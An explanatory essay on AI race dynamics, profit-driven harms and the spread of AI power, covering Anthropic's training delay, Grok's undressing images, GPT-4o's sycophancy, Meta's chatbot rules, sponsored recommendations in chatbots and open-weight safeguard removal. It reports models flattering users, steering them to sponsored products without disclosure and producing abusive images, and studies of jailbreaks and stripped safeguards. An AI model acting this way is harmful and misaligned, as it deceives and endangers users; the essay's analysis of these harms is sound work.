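On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident had prompted the decision this time. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety-related projects.

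At first sight, Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining contradicts the simplest race models, in which a firm that slows down alone loses. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also gone public only 11 days earlier, so it had public shareholders to answer to.

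But the delay probably set Anthropic back by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group. Their median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 6 per cent of six weeks, though they think the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its other research.

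Amodei also announced a measure that may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that if such a wait applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

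For comparison, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15 per cent cap on the compute that goes into making AI more capable would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year if the cap began in January 2027. These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or from its model, so they are not independent checks on each other, and forecasts of this kind are very uncertain. Their ranking, in which limits on research slow AI down more than a late start to one training run does, is more credible than the number of days.

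Amodei proposed a law requiring all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic adopted for itself. Anthropic may have chosen the shorter wait because it was being cautious with an unfamiliar rule, or it may be willing to accept a much longer delay only if its rivals must accept it too, as a prisoner's dilemma predicts.

Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. A few hours of trading are weak evidence, and the shares had fallen the week before, but the rise fits the forecasters' view that Anthropic had given up very little.

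### Can competition reward caution?

Amodei thinks competition can promote safety. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and "market-like forces" lead the others to copy it. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice.

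In the two-firm example, a firm that released early would then lose some staff or customers to its more careful rival. If that loss were worth 15, a first-mover advantage of 20 would shrink to 5, and both firms would wait. This works only where outsiders can tell which firm is more careful. A recruit can ask about a company's published policies, but can hardly judge how well it tests for hidden loyalties.

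Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruitment effect is real but doubts that it justifies the strategy. Anthropic says it must stay near the front to have this influence, but staying there makes everyone else hurry. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place, and he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond certain measured levels until they can understand and monitor AI better, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). When Anthropic suggested a coordinated slowdown earlier in the year, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI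 could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

The race models suggest that an AI company's call for regulation can be both self-interested and sincere. A firm caught in a race gains from a rule that binds everyone, because it can then be careful without losing customers. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about AI companies' public support for regulation. But a company could also voice support while hoping that the rule will never pass, or that it will hurt smaller rivals more. A better sign of sincerity is whether the company accepts a rule that would burden it and lets outsiders check that it complies.

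An agreement to slow down is difficult to check because rivals can see when a developer releases a model but not what it is training. A company could agree to slow down and secretly carry on, and others who suspected this would have reason to do the same. Anthropic said that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute between research, safety work and serving customers, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Developers would then know within months whether their rivals were keeping to the agreement.

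## Does the pursuit of profit lead to harmful products?

A company can profit from a harmful product in three ways. The buyer may want something that hurts other people, the product may exploit the buyer's own weaknesses, or the seller may save money on safeguards. There is a well-documented case of each from 2025 and 2026. The pursuit of users clearly contributed to the first two cases, as did an owner's preferences in one and carelessness in the other. In the third, the company's motive is still unclear.

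### What would a market correct?

If a man would pay $2 for a fake nude picture of a colleague and the picture costs five cents to make, a seller can profit from making it. The harm to her is an externality, meaning that neither the buyer nor the seller bears it, so the market doesn't correct it. Competition between sellers only lowers the price.

Markets are better at correcting products that disappoint their own buyers, but only if the buyers notice. Someone whose chatbot praises a hopeless business plan may not learn the plan was bad until the business fails, and may not blame the chatbot even then. Someone who enjoys the praise will keep using the chatbot. Competition should therefore reduce flattery that people find irritating, but it may increase the kind they like.

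Whether a market punishes poor safeguards depends on whether buyers can see them. A bank can test an AI model on a thousand old loan applications before buying it, but a parent can't easily test how a chatbot talks to a lonely 13-year-old. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of second-hand cars to show that when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they won't pay extra for quality, so the sellers of good products lose out. If a chatbot with better safeguards costs its maker an extra dollar per user each month, the maker can't charge parents that dollar when they can't tell which chatbot is safer.

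### Grok and the undressed photographs

Users of X can ask Grok to alter pictures, and in late 2025 and early 2026 it complied with requests to undress women and children in photographs. This produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, cited by Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Tools for making fake nudes already existed, but people had to go looking for them.

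Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, according to a news report in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). On 6 January X's head of product announced that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but he did not mention the images. American forces had captured Venezuela's president on 3 January, which would also have brought many people to X, so nobody outside the company knows how much the images contributed.

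X also limited Grok's image-making to subscribers paying $8 a month, which one British activist called "the monetization of abuse", The Nation (2026) reported. In mid-January, as the British government threatened action, X said it had stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. According to the law firm Crowell, the block covered all users, but only in places where such editing is illegal.

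That exception is the best evidence that legal pressure led X to change its policy. Customers presumably wanted the same pictures everywhere, but X stopped supplying them where the law forbade it. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026) notes that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission both opened investigations in January. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its global revenue. Even so, Grok was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

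Dodds's *Inside Grok’s pivot to porn* reports that former employees blame Musk's drive to attract users. In The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, two people familiar with xAI say he pressed for popularity in meeting after meeting and championed a measure called "user active seconds". *Elon Musk's AI effort is flopping as he rents out data centers*, Raw Story's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, adds that in the summer of 2025 he personally oversaw a "racy" chatbot and settings that let users make sexualised content.

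Gruber (2026) quotes a news report in which two recent xAI employees estimated that sexual content accounted for well over half of Grok's traffic. Much of that content presumably involved consenting adults and invented characters, which is different from undressing a real person. But a company that depends on loose rules for most of its traffic has a reason not to look closely at what else those rules allow.

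Profit is hard to separate from the owner's views in this case, because Musk decides both the business plan and the content rules. He dismissed British moves against the service as "any excuse for censorship". xAI's rivals want users too, and none of them ran a public account that undressed strangers on request, so the profit motive can't be the whole explanation. But xAI had less to lose than its rivals. One investor told the *Journal* that "OpenAI is Coke, Anthropic is Pepsi and Grok is RC Cola". A minor brand can win customers by selling what the leading brands refuse to sell, and adding more competitors makes it more likely that one of them will try.

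### ChatGPT's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later admitted that the update also fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear "sycophancy".

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. In post-training, OpenAI rewards answers that score well on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

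An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer to a bad business plan scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. If accuracy counts for 80 per cent and approval for the rest, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.72. If accuracy counts for only 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.72. Giving approval too much weight can therefore produce a model that flatters people, even if nobody decided that it should.

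OpenAI tried the new version on a small share of its users, who liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds that, according to four employees, these users were also more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought something was off and set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. The company had no sycophancy test that could block a release, and it released the version based on the user data.

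Users in the trial had preferred the new version, but the public complained about its flattery. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on the Monday. The complaints thus led OpenAI to correct the most blatant flattery within days.

OpenAI did not correct the milder version it restored, despite complaints. Altman had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, and this was one of them, but it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor. OpenAI did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August.

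Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died, including Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. The April update was live for only a few days, so it can't have caused most of these cases, and some of the people might have fallen ill anyway.

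OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. That figure has the same weakness, because it includes people who would have had symptoms without a chatbot. In an earlier study by OpenAI and MIT, which included a month-long trial with 981 people, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have used ChatGPT more.

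Carelessness explains the April release better than greed does. OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and testing for it would have taken little work. Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. But OpenAI's interest in growth influenced which warnings its managers took seriously. They had figures for how often people came back, but the testers could report only an uneasy feeling.

By October the same pressure was working against the safer model, GPT-5, which some users found cold. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced. According to employees who saw the message, he said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and he linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI did not go back to the April model, but it let customers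 choose a friendlier personality.

### Meta's rules for children

In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, as reported in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should accept when building and training the bots. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and compliments on a child's body, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed false medical information and a racist argument about intelligence.

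Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and called the passages about children erroneous. They seem unlikely to have been a drafting mistake, because somebody had decided what was acceptable and written examples of what was and wasn't, and Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the result. They may have approved a very long document without reading every example, which would be more serious carelessness than OpenAI's.

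Meta may have saved money with loose rules. Strict rules require a company to work out which users are children, test how its bots respond to them and accept that some users will leave. But Reuters reported no discussion of costs or revenue, so the case fits the pattern of skimping on safeguards but does not prove that Meta did so to save money. The document also does not show how many children had such conversations or how the conversations affected them. Meta's spokesman conceded that the company had been inconsistent in enforcing its separate ban on sexualised role play with minors.

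Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. It had kept the rules even after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that its bots flirted with teenagers. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Senator Josh Hawley (2025) demanded the company's records and complained that it had backed down only once the rules became public. Meta later blocked its bots from discussing romance or self-harm with teenagers, according to The Decoder (2025). Customers had little to do with these changes, because the chatbots come free with apps that children already use and parents had no way to read the rules.

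### Does training for approval or sales make models worse?

After the GPT-4o episode, many people blamed sycophancy on training that rewards the answers people prefer. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. After learning from examples of good answers but before preference training, the models already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

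The result suggests that a developer that never asked for users' approval would still get a sycophantic model unless it chose its training examples carefully. But the models had only 3 to 8 billion weights and were not trained on user ratings from a product with hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI's diagnosis of its own update could still be right. A warm manner can also do harm by itself. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmer models were more sycophantic as well as less reliable.

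In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models directly for commercial and political success. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and the model learned from the winning pitch. The researchers did the same with election messages and social media posts. They used another AI model to check the models' writing for falsehoods and other harmful content, which became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons.

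The increases sound alarming in relative terms, but most were small in absolute terms:

| Type of message | Model | Harmful content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Llama | Misrepresented product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Election messages | Llama | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media posts | Llama | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

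The figures are for the more elaborate of two training methods, in which the model also learned to predict the customers' reasons. In the sales test, simulated customers and real people both preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's about 56 per cent of the time (520 of 925 choices for real people). The extra false pitches, about three in every thousand, are too few to account for that gain. Most of it probably came from better writing, so a seller could filter out the false pitches and keep nearly all the benefit. But the seller may have little reason to do so, because false pitches hurt only the customers who believe them.

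### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August they were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, as the company announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model infers from the conversation what the user wants, and the system then holds an auction among advertisers.

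Advertising can make long conversations profitable for a company. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each hour of use costs the company 10 cents. The company keeps $19 if the subscriber chats for 10 hours and $10 if they chat for 100, so it has reason to keep people subscribed but not to keep them chatting. If it instead earns 15 cents an hour from advertisements, it makes 50 cents from 10 hours of use and $5 from 100. In practice, advertisers pay for clicks or for results such as purchases in most of ChatGPT's advertising campaigns, so OpenAI also gains when a user acts on an advertisement.

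OpenAI's advertising revenue is still small for a company of its size. It is less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion or more weekly users, and about 2 per cent of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. In April the company forecast $2.5 billion from advertising for the year, according to The Daily Upside, so it has reason to make its advertisements earn more. Axios cites a forecast that advertising in generative AI will be worth $100 billion worldwide by 2030.

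OpenAI promises that advertisements are clearly labelled, stay separate from ChatGPT's answers and do not influence them. An experiment suggests that this separation matters a great deal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a real catalogue using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

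| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

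The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were promoted, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Putting sponsored books first made little difference to how often participants chose them, but persuasion nearly tripled that rate compared with the search engine. Labels and a warning reduced the effect by so little that the reduction could have been chance. All five frontier models in the experiment were about equally persuasive.

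The participants were choosing a free book, and they might have resisted more if they had been spending their savings. They also didn't seem to feel cheated. When they were offered a dollar instead of the book, people the chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship and repeated the offer, the share who kept the book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

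ChatGPT's advertisements, as OpenAI describes them, are more like the sponsored list than the persuasive chatbot. The danger is that this will change. OpenAI says it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. The experiment suggests that a label would do little to protect people if sponsors could pay to influence the answer itself.

AI models would probably favour a sponsor's product if their instructions suggested it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant whose instructions suggested, without insisting, that it favour certain airlines. The models had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of them recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini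 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

These differences show that a developer can train a model to put the user first more often. But even Claude usually failed to mention the sponsorship when it recommended a sponsored product. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended the sponsor, a predatory lender, 71 per cent of the time.

Users have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight experiment on 12 models, with similar results, and found that a short request for a comparison table defeated the sponsored recommendations. But this helps only people who already suspect bias. In the e-book experiment, fewer than one in four of the people the chatbot openly tried to persuade reported any bias.

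### When does caution pay?

Much of the AI industry's revenue comes from businesses, which have good reasons to avoid models that flatter users. A company that uses AI to check contracts loses money when the model approves a bad one, and its staff can count the mistakes. It can also switch to another developer, as the Department of War did within months. Grok's looser rules have not made xAI a leader in the business market, and xAI now rents data centres to Anthropic, which has stricter rules. However, Grok may be behind because it is worse at coding and office work, rather than because of its rules.

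A business that wants a reliable AI model for its own use may still want one that persuades its customers to buy. The imaginary travel company in the flight experiment is also a business buying AI, and the model that sold the most overpriced tickets served it best.

Scandals can also cost money. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths, and X risks a large fine in Britain. But investors seem to have forgiven xAI quickly. Its parent company, SpaceX, had a "blockbuster IPO" within months of the Grok affair, according to the report Gruber quotes. SpaceX had promoted the popularity of its AI video tools before the IPO.

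Some developers have turned down revenue. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public for about two months instead of selling access widely, and gave up military business to keep its limits on surveillance and weapons. Both decisions cost it revenue in the short term, though they may have helped its reputation with other customers.

OpenAI gave up a profitable use much earlier. In 2020 its researchers became worried about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create artificial friends. Many users fell in love with these friends. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, found that the underlying model sometimes gave disturbing advice about suicide and eating disorders. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. In October 2025, the month of the Code Orange, Altman announced that adults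 would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

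## Would spreading AI more widely make exploitation less likely?

Spreading AI more widely makes exploitation harder for bad actors who need to control most AI systems, such as someone trying to slant the political news that a whole country gets from chatbots. But it makes exploitation easier for those who need only one model that will answer, such as someone who wants help making a poison.

### One system or ten?

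Suppose a country relies on a single AI system, and in any year there is a 5 per cent chance that a bad actor gains control of it. Now suppose the country relies on ten systems instead, each with the same risk, and that an attack on one doesn't affect the others. The chance that all ten stay safe is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so there is about a 40 per cent chance that a bad actor gains control of at least one. The chance that bad actors gain control of all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

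| What the harm requires | One system | Ten independent systems | Ten systems with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of any one system | 5% | 40% | 28% |
| Control of at least two | 5% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Control of at least three | 5% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Control of every system | 5% | Almost zero | 2% |

The chance for the single system is the same in every row, because whoever controls it controls everything. Centralisation is much safer when one leak is enough to cause harm, but much more dangerous when the harm requires control of everything. With these numbers, ten independent systems are safer than one if a bad actor needs to control at least three of them.

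In the last column each system still has a 5 per cent chance of falling into the wrong hands, but 2 percentage points of that come from a flaw in software that all ten use. An attacker who finds the flaw gets all ten at once, so the chance of losing everything rises from one in ten trillion to one in 50. Adding another 90 systems with the same software would not bring it below one in 50. The chance of losing at least one falls, but only because the failures tend to happen together.

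Real AI systems have a lot in common. Cotra expects developers to train them in broadly similar ways, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. For example, ten hospitals might buy chatbots from ten suppliers that all use the same developer's model, running in the same cloud provider's data centres.

The example also assumes that ten developers would protect their systems as well as one would. If smaller firms spent less on security and each had a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system, a bad actor would have a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one.

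For some harms, the number of systems makes no difference on average. If a bad actor uses a chatbot to give its users slanted advice, the expected share of people affected is 5 per cent whether there is one system or ten with equal numbers of users. But with ten systems, people who still get honest advice can notice that something is wrong with the other systems.

### A few supervised developers

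Governments find it easiest to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists when only a few companies have them. Inspectors can visit every developer, and each developer can monitor its customers and close accounts. A developer can also let defenders use a model first. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced the model, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which has similar hacking abilities. Defenders still had to fix the vulnerabilities they found, but without the delay attackers could have started looking at the same time.

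This arrangement helps insiders and heads of government. An inspector who answers to the president can stop a terrorist from using a model but would struggle to stop the president. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026), who runs Tech Against Terrorism, notes that a government can have a closed model withdrawn because it runs in one place, under one operator. The Commerce Department used this control in June 2026, and a government with worse motives would have it too.

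### Many competing developers

If several developers are about equally capable, customers and governments can use one company's AI to check another's, so no chief executive can force everyone else to accept their demands. Cotra writes that if one company pulled far ahead, the police and the army might depend on it completely, and we might have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude".

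Competition does less to stop an outsider, who can try one developer after another until one is careless enough. It also helps a government that wants a compliant supplier, as the Department of War showed when it quickly replaced Claude.

Cotra points out a further conflict between spreading AI more widely and keeping it safe and under control, because a tighter race leaves developers less time for safety work. Suppose a new model needs four months of safety work. A developer that is six months ahead of its rivals can do all of it and still release first. A developer that is one month ahead loses its lead if it does more than a month's work. So a narrow lead stops a developer from dominating others but also discourages it from being careful. The conflict isn't inevitable, because a company with a long lead might use it to make its AI even more capable instead, and the economic models give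 conflicting results on whether more competitors mean more danger.

Governments would also find it hard to keep developers equally capable, because they would have to hold back the leader or share its methods with the others, and sharing them would give thieves more places to steal them from. Cotra is more interested in rules that would make a leading company less dangerous. Besides requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, Cotra would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it difficult for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model otherwise, and a third party would check that companies complied. This is a promising defence against an executive but a weaker one against a head of government, who may be able to change the law or choose the third party.

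### Open-weight release

Publishing a model's weights spreads control further than competition does. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), sees this as the best reason to have open models, because it keeps power from concentrating in a few hands. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't send its data to the developer, and the developer can't change or withdraw the model. The order that cut off Claude Fable 5 overnight would not have affected copies that people had already downloaded.

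Open weights also let outsiders look inside a model for hidden behaviour, which customers of a closed model cannot do, and they let countries that will never build a frontier model run a capable one under their own laws. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued when it launched GLM-5.3 that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced cyber-defence tools, not just a few companies with closed models.

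Open release therefore protects against a dominant developer and against a government that would use such a developer as a choke point. But it also helps criminals and terrorists, because nobody can cut off their access to the model. It helps a dictator who wants AI for surveillance too, since an open-weight model has no supplier that could refuse the job, as Anthropic did.

Releasing a model's weights spreads power less evenly than it may seem, though. A citizen and a hyperscaler can download the same weights, but the hyperscaler can run a million copies. Even one copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, is too large for a home computer. Many people also get their models from the same website, Hugging Face, which Nvidia bought in 2026. Companies on both sides of the debate over open models have a financial interest in it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the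 United States to develop more open models, and Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them. Anthropic, which urges caution, sells access to closed models.

### How do safeguards compare?

Open-weight models with their safeguards in place are not always less safe than closed ones. In a 2026 pilot test, Hadley's organisation asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism. Almost a third of the nearly 2,500 responses gave meaningful help. Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude ranked safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind.

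Models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the user openly meant harm, and with 42 per cent when the user claimed to be a researcher. The testers asked each question only once and did not try to get round refusals, so a persistent user would probably get help more often.

Modifying a model makes a larger difference. Third parties had removed the safeguards from two of the 27, which complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the research group FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and found that people could remove the safeguards from every one, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Filters outside the model do not help once its weights are public, because whoever runs the model can leave the filters out.

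Developers can make tampering harder by removing dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) estimates that this makes a model about ten times as resistant to harmful retraining. That could deter a casual user, but Casper says a moderate amount of further training still defeats the best current methods.

Most criminals don't have to modify a model themselves. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counted more than 6,500 models on the site in July that were labelled as having had their safeguards removed. In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks, but the same user still offered another modified version in November. Some people want such models for legitimate reasons, like testing their own security or writing violent fiction, so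 the number of models is a poor guide to how much they are misused.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own hosted models. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, and the same techniques never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic chose the tests and competes with Z.ai, so this alone would not be conclusive. But the UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards hardly got in the way when it tested other recent open-weight models. Hosted models have also been exploited through jailbreaks and stolen accounts in the past two years, but their developers can repair a weakness for everyone once they find it.

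### Have open-weight models done more harm?

A model's abilities limit how dangerous it can be without safeguards. To test how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become, OpenAI retrained it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that even then it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. This experiment is close to the test Hadley argues every developer should run before publishing a powerful model, which is to try to remove its safeguards. He says he knows of no major release that came with such a test.

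That reassurance depends on how capable the open-weight model is. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company's network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the testers had switched off the American models' filters, so the results compare the models' skill rather than their safety.

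GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap with Claude Mythos Preview within weeks. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

There is less evidence of actual harm. Hadley's organisation has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. They involved at least 11 AI tools, but the totals don't show how many of those tools were open-weight or whether the attackers would have managed without AI. Criminals' preference for open-weight models is clearest in child abuse imagery. Casper says offenders favour these models because they can run them on their own devices, where there is little moderation.

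Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious cyberattack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. Blanco reports that Lambert saw this as weakening the case for a ban. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) called it the moment when AI's cyber risks "started to materialize", but thought the strain on security teams suggested that the system was working, because more people were now repairing software.

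Disclosures are not attacks, and some of them come from defenders using AI. But the lack of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 is also weak evidence of safety, because an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with the model's developer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since named cheap open models as one cause of a rise in attacks, along with illegally resold access to hosted models. The evidence that people can remove the safeguards is much stronger than the evidence that open release has already done more harm than hosting.

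Developers also have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) considers. Z.ai, for example, held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is short compared with the months that Anthropic's partners had. A developer could instead wait until defenders had fixed most of the vulnerabilities the model could find, or publish only models that would add little to what criminals can already do. But the longer a developer waits, the less its open model does to balance the power of whoever has the newest one.

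### A public or international project

If the danger comes from companies racing for profit, governments could build the most capable AI themselves. A public project would have no shareholders to satisfy and, if it were the only project, no rival to beat. The threat it would guard against best is a chief executive with a private agenda. But it would also put the best AI directly under the head of government, whom Torges considers the most likely person to seize lasting power. A commenter on Cotra's essay thinks partial or full nationalisation is more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worries that the executive branch would then control what AI systems are trained to value.

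An international project could divide that control. Suppose three governments run one, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of coming under a leader who would misuse it. If all three must approve any change to the model's training goals, the chance that all three have such leaders is one in 8,000 (0.05³). But if each government also keeps a copy of the weights, the chance that at least one misuses its copy is 14 per cent. The governments should therefore make decisions jointly without each keeping a copy, which requires putting the computers somewhere no member could easily seize them.

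That would be hard to negotiate. CERN, the European physics laboratory that people often suggest as a model, has worked since 1954, but its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A project that built the world's most capable hacking system could not publish its results, and its members would be tempted to use the system for military work.

A closer comparison is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal for an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The United States would have kept its own bombs until the system was working, and the Soviet Union refused. The country with the best AI today would face a similar choice between giving up its lead first and asking its rivals to trust it.

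Smaller public projects avoid this problem but achieve less. Since 2024, a US pilot has given researchers access to computing power and AI models. This can help them study AI independently of the big companies, but it doesn't give them a frontier model of their own.

### Making society harder to hurt

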